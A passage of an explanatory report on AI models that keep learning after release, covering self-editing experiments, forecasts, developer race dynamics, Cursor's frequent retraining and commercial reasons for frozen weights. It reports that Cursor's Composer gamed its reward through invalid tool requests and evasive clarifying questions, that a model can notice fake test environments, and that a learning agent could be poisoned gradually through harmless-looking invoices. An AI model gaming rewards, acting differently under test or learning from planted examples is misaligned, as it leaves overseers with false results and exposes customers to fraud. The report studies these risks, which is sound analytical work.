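None of the smaller models improved itself. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion made edits that broke it and then withdrew them, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. They may be right, but each smaller model completed only one session of self-editing. The largest model also withdrew its edit in the session where it had the same token limit as the others. Its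 successes came under a lower limit, which left time for more tests.

In another experiment, the largest model repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced a few rows of weights with noise. The copy solved nothing before the repair and 33.0 percent of problems after it, compared with 58.5 percent for the original. This was not strictly self-repair, because an undamaged model did the repairing. But it shows that the model could find a fault among billions of weights when told only that some were corrupted.

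Unlike the other methods, direct editing makes each change a short program that a person can read and reverse. Weight changes are usually illegible, but anyone can understand "add 0.5 to this setting in 48 layers", even if nobody can predict everything the change will do.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article produced by an automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after the paper appeared. It also describes a similar earlier experiment in which MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016 percent of a small model's weights, raising that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. As in the preprint, the edits stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra failed to improve another small model that rarely repeated itself, which suggests that both experiments depended on finding a model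 with a large and simple fault.

### How close this is to a product

The table compares the methods on what matters most for long use.

| | SEAL | Sleep | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 7 billion weights | 8 billion | 27 billion |
| Do gains build up over many updates? | Later updates can erase earlier ones | Mostly kept across two languages; longer use untested | Untested; every session starts afresh |
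| Forgetting | A known problem, which *STABLE* tries to limit | Low in the two-language test | Measured only on mathematics |
| Outside replication | Behrouz and colleagues report a similar score for it as a baseline | None reported | None reported |

In his 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche argues that models that keep learning after release may be nearer than most people assume. By an overhang he means an ability that is nearly in place and could appear suddenly once someone supplies a missing part. Language models already store more facts in their weights than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and their context windows hold hundreds of pages that they can search and use at once. But they lack a way to move what is in the context window into the weights. Knoche thinks that if a fairly simple method can do this, models could go quickly from learning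 nothing on the job to learning faster than people do.

He bases this on Hope and on Titans, an earlier Google design with a memory module that updates its own weights as it processes text, changing them more when the text is surprising. He expects techniques like these to reach frontier models fairly soon, and notes that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned that future Gemini models could include Titans.

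The main weakness of these methods is that they have been tested only on models much smaller than frontier models. By Knoche's account, the largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, although the researchers also converted an existing model with 8 billion. Since forgetting may get worse as models grow, success at these sizes may not carry over, and Knoche accepts that nobody knows whether it will. He adds that giving each user separate weights would undo much of the saving from serving many people with one model. He therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a developer computes offline and shares among many users, or custom models for companies that can afford them.

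His argument establishes that the obstacle may be engineering rather than a missing scientific idea, but not when developers will overcome it. The sleep paper has since added a more developed way of moving knowledge into slow weights, as he would have predicted, but its experiments still go no further than models with 8 billion weights. Frontier developers may have gone further in private. They have strong reasons not to publish a method that gives them an advantage, so the published record probably understates how close they are, by an unknown amount.

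### Forecasts

People inside the leading companies have tended to give earlier dates than people outside them, although they often mean different things by continual learning.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted at the end of 2025 that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. He didn't define "satisfying", so the forecast is hard to score. If he meant a general model that updates its weights from use, the prediction is very likely to fail, because no frontier developer was known to have announced one by late November 2026. He could argue that it came true if better notes count, given this year's memory features from OpenAI and Anthropic.

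Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, which means by early 2028. He added that models could do most economically valuable work without it. If that is true, solving it matters less.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, estimated in November 2025 that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Such a system would have to do much more than absorb a company's documents overnight, and one year of published research could do little to confirm or refute his estimate.

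Patel's forecasts are the most specific. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. That December he predicted that developers would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. The new memory systems fit the first part of the December prediction fairly well, though their developers mostly call them "memory" or "dreaming".

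For weight updates, Search Engine Journal offers a test that is easier to check. If no Google model announcement mentions periodic updates between releases by about spring 2028, its writer will conclude that the sleep work has remained research. He adds that the idea would also fail commercially if one sleep cycle cost about as much as a training run.

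## How competition would push developers to let models learn

Even if updating methods become cheap and reliable, a developer must still decide whether using them is worth the risk, and that depends partly on what its rivals do. A simple game with hypothetical numbers shows how two developers could both release models that learn, even though each would prefer that both keep their models frozen.

### A game with two developers

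Two developers split a market worth 100, so each earns 50 while both freeze their models. If one lets its model learn, it takes customers worth 20 from the frozen rival. It also expects to lose 8 through extra computing, lawsuits and customers put off by bad updates. It therefore earns 50 + 20 − 8 = 62, and the rival earns 30. If both let their models learn, neither takes customers from the other but both lose 8, so each earns 42.

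| | B freezes | B lets its model learn |
|---|---|---|
| A freezes | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 62 |
| A lets its model learn | A 62, B 30 | A 42, B 42 |

If A expects B to freeze its model, A earns 62 instead of 50 by letting its own model learn. If A expects B to let its model learn, A earns 42 instead of 30 by doing the same. A gains 12 either way, and so does B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both let their models learn and earn 42 each, although each would earn 50 if both froze their models.

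Write g for the revenue a learning model takes from a frozen rival and c for the private loss, meaning the loss that falls on the developer itself. Learning pays against a frozen rival if

50 + g − c > 50

and against a learning rival if

50 − c > 50 − g

Both conditions reduce to g > c. If the private loss c were 25, a developer that let its model learn would earn 45 instead of 50 against a rival that froze its model, and 25 instead of 30 against one that let its model learn. Both developers would therefore freeze their models even without a rule requiring it.

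This condition leaves out harm to people who never bought the model, so developers would make the same choice whether a learning model did 1 or 1,000 in outside harm. That harm matters to them only if they have to pay for it. If courts made a developer pay a fraction f of outside harm H, the condition would become g > c + fH. With H at 100, the developers in the example would freeze their models once f rose above 12 percent.

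The market in the game also has a fixed size. If learning made AI more useful, and both developers earned an extra 10 when both used it, each would get 52 and neither would want to go back to freezing its models. Only outsiders would then have a reason to object. Growth of that kind is plausible. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, an interview with Microsoft's chief executive, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that annualised revenue from AI programming agents had grown from about $500 million to $5–6 billion in a year.

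Developers have less reason to let models learn when they compete over many quarters. If the rival copies the method after one quarter, the first mover earns 62 in that quarter and 42 in each later one. After three quarters it has earned 146, compared with 150 if both had kept their models frozen. A developer that expects to be copied quickly should therefore keep its models frozen, provided that it trusts its rival to do the same and that being first brings no lasting lead.

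### Losses that developers share

A bad enough failure would also hurt the rival, perhaps by frightening customers away from AI agents in general. Suppose each learning model costs both developers 10 in this way. A developer that lets its model learn while its rival stays frozen now earns 52, still more than the 50 it would earn if both froze, and the rival earns 20. If both let their models learn, each earns 22, which is still more than the 20 it would earn by freezing alone. Both end up with less than half of what they would have earned if both had frozen, because each ignores the damage it does to the other and can't escape the other's damage by freezing.

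The economist Li Gan studies a similar problem in the speed of AI research in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three. In the model, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule set in their joint interest would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

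These figures don't measure the pressure on real developers. Gan assumes the racing speed and then sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose that speed, and the 75 percent figure comes from another group's scenario. Gan's model also leaves out losses to everyone outside the companies. But the same reasoning applies to letting AI models learn, since a developer that freezes its models while its rivals don't gives up revenue and is still exposed to its rivals' accidents.

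The condition g > c also assumes that people weigh private losses calmly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

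Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. The rival's behaviour mattered more. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than those ahead. The researchers found these patterns after their planned comparisons had failed, so other experiments need to confirm them. Individuals in a short game may also behave differently from companies with lawyers and boards. But the results suggest that the threat of private losses might restrain developers less once a rival has made an unsafe choice.

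### Pooled lessons and the reward for moving first

Copies of a model could combine what they learn more easily than employees can. Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) imagined copies working across the economy and pooling their lessons, so that a single AI in effect learns every job. Each new customer would give such a model more to learn from, and its improvements would attract more customers. Economists call this increasing returns, and it could give the first developer to benefit from it a lead that rivals couldn't close by imitation.

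When Patel put this to Satya Nadella, Nadella agreed that if one model were the most widely used, saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match". *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes him as adding that no model has that position. Even a large lead can shrink quickly. Dylan Patel estimates that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, went from well over half of its market to under a quarter in a year. But this doesn't show that a lead built on pooled experience would shrink as fast. Cursor, one of the rivals that caught up, was itself retraining a model on its users' responses by September 2025.

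Suppose a first mover has 70 customers, and a rival with 30 lets its model start learning a year later. If those numbers stay constant, after two years the leader has 140 customer-years of experience and the rival has 30. After three years, they have 210 and 60. If every customer-year adds the same improvement, the gap grows from 110 to 150. If each doubling of experience adds the same improvement, the lead shrinks from 2.2 doublings to 1.8, and eventually approaches 1.2. Whether the first mover's lead grows or shrinks therefore depends on whether later customer-years improve the model as much as earlier ones did.

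Patel doubts that pooling would end competition. He observes, in a passage quoted by a commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, that developers were expected to gain self-reinforcing advantages from chat users and synthetic data, yet competition became fiercer. The commenter accepted that consulting might eventually offer few new lessons, but expected that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would notice something important that the others had missed. If so, pooling would matter most in the jobs where learning is most valuable.

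Companies may also refuse to share what their models learn. Pathways AI, a newsletter, describes future models that would update their weights every night with what they learned that day in one organisation. Developers could combine these models by averaging their weights, which often preserves much of what each has learned. Pathways AI expects privacy and security concerns to prevent this between companies, but not within one. Nadella wants every organisation to "own the learning loop" that captures its knowledge, according to *Satya Nadella*, a page of annotated quotations. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this, because it sells access to many developers' models.

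Moving first could benefit a developer even without pooling. A company whose agent had spent a year learning its work would lose what the agent had learned if it switched to another developer. Stored notes already create some of this lock-in, but customers can often copy them into a rival product. Changes to the model's weights would create more, because customers can't copy weights that the developer keeps.

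### Two older arguments

The idea that competition undermines cautious designs predates today's chatbots. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern compares AIs that only give answers for people to act on with agents that act for themselves. His economic argument is that people slow the system down. If a person's check takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed, so a company that removes the check can outcompete one that keeps it.

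Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from and find out whether their actions worked. In one of his examples, which is close to learning in deployment, an image-recognition system that gets rewards from users will return more relevant results. He concludes that relying on tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium".

Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so it should do at least as well as a tool. The same reasoning would favour a model that can update its weights, since it could leave them unchanged. But the argument holds only if the model can tell which updates will help. Gwern accepts a similar limit for agents, which need enough data to learn when not to act. With current updating methods, a change that looks useful can erase older skills, so a model that learns may end up worse than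 a frozen one.

Only part of Gwern's argument has been confirmed so far. Developers now sell agents that act on their own for hours, as he expected, but the agents' weights apparently stay fixed in use, so demand for agents hasn't forced developers to sell models that learn. Gwern also grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain. This makes his argument hard to refute and of little use for predicting timing.

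*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between winning and safety. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own.

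Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which AI teams can give up safety to move faster. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, μ is the importance of capability relative to safety, and e is the enmity between teams. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. If μ and e are both 1, that chance is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero with two teams and 60 percent with five. If two teams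 know each other's capability at the original level of enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader cuts safety when the other team is close behind.

Some of these assumptions exaggerate the pressure to let AI models learn. The race model has a single winner, but several AI companies can earn large revenues at once. The race also ends when one team finishes, whereas a developer that regrets letting an AI model learn can stop the updates and reload the old weights, although it can't undo harm already done. The assumption that a team loses everything if it causes a disaster understates the pressure, because it gives each team a strong reason to be careful, while a faulty update might mainly hurt people outside the company.

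The assumption about knowledge is harder to judge. Rivals can buy and test one another's products, so today's market is closer to the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which teams know one another's capabilities, which is usually the more dangerous version. But Gan cites recent work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. The models may disagree because Armstrong and colleagues describe a single choice, while firms that hold back over time need to see whether their rivals are holding back too.

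The parameter μ may be the most useful part of the model for understanding today's market. When μ is large, differences in capability decide the race and teams gain little by taking risks. Developers are in a similar position as long as new releases improve their products far more than learning from use would. Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's essay, guessed that developers hadn't tried more ambitious learning in deployment because easier gains were available elsewhere. If he is right, the pressure to let models learn would increase as those gains ran out.

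### Cursor's models

As Patel points out, developers have a reason to release any innovation quickly, so the first models that learn from use may well be crude. Another commenter on his essay, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, described a gradual route in which developers train models further on new data, partly from real work, every week and eventually every day. Cursor, which makes programming tools, already updates its specialised models more than once a day.

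Cursor began with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and that the company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. Speed matters because the training method needs examples produced by the current version of the model.

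Jain gives a simplified example of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab learns to show a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted almost the same number of suggestions for the same amount of work. The benefit was fewer interruptions, and the figures don't show that Tab became better at programming.

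Composer is Cursor's agent for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an update cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version, partly on its own programming benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Each version stays frozen until the next replaces it, so Composer doesn't learn during a conversation.

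In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. These gains would be useful across a large business, but they are small and far from what Patel means by learning a job. The post also gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would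 have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt to cheat acts as a bug report. This is true of failures that users notice and the reward counts. But when Composer made a broken tool request, which was useless to the user, it received no penalty because Cursor discarded the example. A hidden security flaw could be worse, since the user might keep the code and Cursor would record a success.

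Training on real work also avoids a problem with practice environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment. Competitors can copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives instructions for building a similar loop from the suggestions users accept and reject. But competitors can't easily match Cursor's number of users, which is where increasing returns would come from.

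It isn't clear how much the frequent updates have helped Cursor compete. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, cost $0.44 per task in one comparison, against $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, and came fairly close to the leading agents in quality. However, Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, attributes its improvements to larger-scale training, better practice environments and new learning methods. Much of Composer's ability also came from another developer's training, because Cursor started from the same open-weight checkpoint as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

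### From a programming tool to a general model

Programming suits this kind of learning unusually well. Tab gets feedback as soon as a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, and Composer usually gets it within an hour. Millions of people do similar work, and they can often run the code to see whether it works or restore the previous version if it doesn't. A general model also gives advice about medical problems, business plans and marriages. Users may not learn for months whether that advice was good, and rewarding answers they like could teach the model to flatter them.

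Even in programming, feedback will become scarcer as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours or less often, though users will then judge a finished result, which should give a clearer signal. The developer of a general model also has more to test before each update, because the model may have dangerous abilities unrelated to code. Cursor's five-hour cycle therefore doesn't show that a general model could safely be updated as often.

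But the largest developers of general models also sell programming agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and could collect much the same feedback as Cursor. More than a year after Jain described the method, neither company is known to update its models' weights this way. They may expect too little extra revenue to justify the risk, or they may gain more from releasing their next model. If Cursor or another competitor started taking their customers with a model that learned from use, their first response would probably be in programming.

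## Commercial reasons to keep weights fixed, and where they are weakest

Anthropic and OpenAI may have reasons other than safety for not updating their programming agents from live use. Even a developer that cared only about profit would find it cheaper and simpler to sell most customers a model with fixed weights.

### The cost of private weights

To answer a question, an AI chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to its processing units, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. Developers therefore collect requests from many users into a batch, move the weights once and apply them to everyone's text. This works only if everyone is using the same weights.

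Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so one copy takes up a terabyte. Cursor's Composer 2.5 has a similar number of weights, 1.04 trillion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The developer could give each customer a private copy, or keep one shared model and give each customer add-on weights that take up 1 gigabyte, 0.1 percent of the model's size.

| Customers | A private copy each | One shared model plus private add-ons |
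|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 1.001 terabytes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 terabytes (1 petabyte) | 2 terabytes |
| 1 million | 1 million terabytes (1 exabyte) | 1,001 terabytes (about 1 petabyte) |

Storage costs alone wouldn't rule out private copies. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, a one-terabyte copy would cost $20 a month to store, and a one-gigabyte add-on would cost 2 cents. But to run the model, chips must hold the weights in their own fast memory, which is much scarcer than storage. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of fast memory, a private copy ties up at least five chips while its owner is using it. With a shared copy, the same chips might serve a hundred customers at once, so private copies would need about a hundred times as much hardware per active customer.

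Add-on weights avoid most of this cost. The usual kind is LoRA, which SEAL also used. Take a block of weights W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. The add-on consists of a block A with 10,000 rows and 5 columns, and a block B with 5 rows and 10,000 columns. Together they hold 100,000 numbers, or 0.1 percent of W. If x is the list of numbers that represents a piece of a user's text, the output is

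xW + xAB

As *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains, the chip can calculate xW for the whole batch together, because W is the same for every customer. It then calculates each customer's xAB separately and adds it to that customer's xW.

Companies already use this method widely. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes business cloud services that run thousands of specialised add-ons on one base model. *Scute* (2026) served 1,024 customers from a single workstation graphics card, an RTX A6000, using add-ons of a few megabytes each. It produced 932 tokens a second, about twice the rate of a standard system running the same add-ons in a bulkier form. Because add-ons vary widely in size and popularity, placing them carefully also saves money. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that moving them between chips according to size and demand cut the number of chips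 needed by up to half.

However, these figures cover serving add-ons, not updating them. If a million customers each had an add-on that learned every night, and each update took one chip a minute, the developer would need about 700 chips running continuously. Testing each new version for an hour of chip time would require about 42,000 more. Testing private weights could therefore cost far more than storing them, and a developer under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to test only a sample.

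A gigabyte is probably enough to hold what an agent learns in a job. It fits a billion one-byte weights, or 40 for each of the 25 million tokens the agent in the earlier example reads in six months. Catastrophic forgetting would still be a problem.

The investor Tunguz expects learning for individual users to be profitable only where personalisation is valuable enough. A programming agent that learns a company's code might justify the expense, partly because the customer would find it harder to leave. For a one-off customer support question, a shared frozen model is just as good and much cheaper to run.

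Serving costs discourage private learning, but they give a developer no reason to avoid a single model that learns from everyone. Composer's users all get the same new weights, so each version costs no more to serve than a frozen model of the same size.

### Fixed versions

Businesses build software around a model and want it to behave tomorrow as it did in their tests. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, told IBM's magazine that AI relies on fixed weights to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He thought a model that kept learning could become more personal but might treat users differently and raise security problems.

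OpenAI sells dated versions of its models to businesses that build on them. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, for example, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. To give customers time to test a replacement, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule. It also advises them to compare the two models' results on typical requests. OpenAI doesn't always give six months' notice, since its list shows only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

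This kind of checking would be impossible with a model that changed as often as Composer. If a bank took a week to approve a version and the developer released a new one every five hours, about 33 newer versions would be out by the time the bank finished. The bank would need the developer to keep the approved version running.

Demand for stability preserves a market for frozen models, but it doesn't stop developers from selling learning ones too. A developer could sell a fixed version to the bank and a learning version to everyone else. People who use a chatbot app already accept changes they didn't choose, and a programmer may care more about getting better suggestions than identical ones.

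More frequent ordinary releases could also provide some of the benefits of learning after deployment, because they keep a model's general knowledge and skills up to date while leaving each version frozen. But they wouldn't teach the model a particular company's unwritten habits.

### Training on customers' data

A model needs records of its work to learn from it, and the leading developers have promised not to train on most business customers' records. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version online in late November 2026, state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." OpenAI (2026) tells business customers, "We do not train our models on your data by default." Google Cloud has promised much the same unless the customer gives permission, and its documentation for one product, *Data governance and generative AI*, states that "Foundation models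 are frozen".

Without such promises, a bank might fear that a shared model would learn its plans and reveal them to a competitor. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still allow it to fine-tune a model on a customer's data if the training is solely for that customer's use of the service. They also describe a programme in which customers can let Anthropic train its models on their data more generally. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a similar option for companies that build on its models.

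Consumers get less protection. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, allow Anthropic to train on users' material unless they opt out. Even if they opt out, Anthropic may use feedback they send and material it flags for safety review. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained models on how individual subscribers use its programming assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts its business plans from the change.

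Serving costs favor a shared model that learns, but contracts keep it from using most business data without permission. A private model can use that data but costs more to run, though add-on weights make it affordable for some customers. Developers could also offer discounts to customers who agree to share their data. The contract terms can change too. Anthropic can revise its terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

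### Deliberate corruption and liability

A model that learns from use gives outsiders a way to tamper with the product. A developer that fine-tunes a model on a customer's files can check them all before training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could feed harmful examples to a learning agent one at a time, which would make them much harder to detect.

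Suppose a dishonest supplier wants a company's accounting agent to stop asking for a second approval on its invoices. The supplier sends fifty small, correct invoices, each with a plausible reason why one approval is enough, and the agent's weights gradually change until it learns to skip the second approval. Then the supplier sends a large false invoice. No single message looks like an attack. A filter or an accountant might have noticed what the agent had learned if it were stored in a written note, but not when it was stored in the weights.

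Giving each company its own weights would confine the damage from an attack to that company, but attackers could still influence those weights, because an agent at work reads emails and web pages written by strangers. A developer could withhold each update until a monitoring system approved the exchange that produced it, but the monitor would still have to detect an attack spread across dozens of invoices that each look harmless.

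Fear of lawsuits gives developers another reason for caution, though their contracts limit how much customers can claim. Anthropic provides its business services "as is" and, for most claims, limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, a company that pays $200,000 a year could recover at most 4 percent of its loss if an agent's mistake costs it $5 million. Anthropic caps its liability for test features at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, so the limit would be even lower if it offered learning as a test feature.

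OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for their agents: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." A customer might accept this more readily for an agent whose weights haven't changed since the customer tested it than for one that has since learned from thousands of exchanges.

These contracts don't bind outsiders harmed by an agent, but learning would complicate outsiders' claims too. Both sides can rerun a request on a frozen model's weights, but if the model keeps learning, they would need a copy from the day of the accident. A year of nightly copies of a 1-gigabyte add-on is 365 gigabytes per customer, which is affordable for a bank but expensive across a million small accounts. A developer might therefore keep only recent copies, and the relevant version might no longer exist by the time anyone sued.

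### Inside the developer's own company

Most of these restraints are weak when a developer uses a learning model internally. One copy could learn from all its staff, so the terabyte in the example would be a trivial expense, and the developer would have only one series of versions to test. Customer contracts don't stop the developer from training on its own employees' work. If an update made the model worse, the developer could reload the previous day's weights without giving six months' notice.

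GitHub followed a similar order with Copilot. It first trained its models on Microsoft employees' use of the product, and reported that users then accepted more of the suggestions in several languages. It later began training on data from individual subscribers, but not from businesses. This was apparently ordinary training for later releases rather than continuous learning, but it shows that a company's own staff are the easiest people to learn from.

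The possible reward is also greatest here, because a model that learned to do AI research could help its developer build the next one. The risk of corruption is lower because a company knows who its employees are, although an agent that reads the web would still take in text from strangers. If the agent damages only the company's own systems, the company may not face a lawsuit.

### One large customer

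A large company could get many of the same advantages from a private model. If a bank's 50,000 employees share one private copy, the terabyte comes to 20 megabytes per employee. The bank owns most of the records the model would learn from, and it can negotiate over testing, saved versions and damages. It would also keep its competitors from getting what the model learned.

Some of the pieces are already on sale. OpenAI promises business customers exclusive use of their custom models. Google Cloud describes models that it builds automatically from a customer's data and uses only within that customer's project. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to individual organisations. Composer's training on real use would suit such tailoring well.

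OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that the market for private weights may be smaller than this implies. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. In July it stopped new training by organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training. OpenAI gives no reason, but customers may have found that better general models made fine-tuning unnecessary, or OpenAI may prefer to arrange it individually with large companies.

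Existing fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Learned add-ons would also depend on their base model, because an add-on trained for one model generally won't work on the next. The bank would have to keep the records behind each lesson and train a new add-on on them, whereas it could give its written notes to the new model immediately.

### Open-weight models

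Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, train it on their own records without the developer's permission, and keep both the data and the resulting model in-house. The developer can test the checkpoint it publishes, but it can't inspect what users do to their copies or recall those copies if something goes wrong.

This option also works for large models. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built Composer 2.5 by adapting an open-weight model with a trillion weights instead of training one from scratch. Smaller companies could use add-ons on a smaller model. They would still have to pay for hardware and guard against corrupted data, and many would lack the skill to notice when an update had damaged the model. These obstacles will keep most users, but not all, on the published weights.

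*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will give the general public agents whose weights can drift without limit in ways nobody can read. The paper suggests that limited, readable updates may be enough to automate most white-collar jobs but, citing Byrnes, that harder work such as mathematics or cancer research might require unlimited changes to the weights.

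The post therefore describes a plausible arrangement in which companies keep their unrestricted learners mostly for themselves and share them only with highly trusted partners on difficult research. Everyone else would get snapshots, which are frozen copies of the internal model, as often as the company could test them thoroughly, with each replacing the last. If testing took six weeks and the internal model learned every night, the public version would be at least 42 updates behind it.

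The arrangement depends on regulators not pressing companies to avoid a large gap between what they use and what they sell, and on open-weight rivals not forcing companies to release unrestricted learners. According to the post, open-weight agents of this kind are likely to appear once continual learning is widespread. If they were much more capable than agents with limited updates, closed developers might feel compelled to follow. The post expresses uncertainty about how likely the internal arrangement is.

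An open-weight model that starts out weaker than a closed one can apply that pressure only if it learns enough to make up the difference. Until then, customers have no reason to switch. If the closed developer releases a better snapshot every two months, the open-weight model also has to keep up with those improvements. It is more likely to succeed at a narrow task with plenty of feedback, such as maintaining one company's code, than as a general assistant.

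If the methods become reliable, freezing could therefore end years earlier in some settings than in others. It would most likely end first in developers' own offices and among expert users of open-weight models. Large companies could follow once they can afford to test private updates. Consumer chatbots are harder to predict, because their terms already allow training on many conversations, but millions of strangers could corrupt a shared model that learned from them. The public might still be using frozen snapshots long after developers stop freezing the models they use themselves.

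## What safety testing loses when a released model keeps learning

A frozen model keeps the weights that testers examined, so whatever was true of them during testing is still true a year later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if a model M learned from its users, they would soon be using M′ and then M″, and nobody would have tested either.

Freezing a model keeps a correct test result from going out of date, though the tests may still have missed a danger, or the model may behave differently in use. In thought experiments about CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant, the Initiative suggests three ways that results could go out of date as the model learns, even without a hostile user. CodeBot could learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It could learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a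 good reason, and gradually refuse less. Or it could become more cautious whenever a conversation resembles a test.

Developers also run software that monitors a released model's inputs, outputs and reasoning for signs of trouble. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate these monitors on the released checkpoint. If the model keeps learning, the monitors could therefore become less reliable while the test results are also going out of date.

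### Why a small, harmless update can matter

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers can guarantee that the model will stay safe after one small update on harmless material. This is because two networks can answer every question identically and still react differently to the same update.

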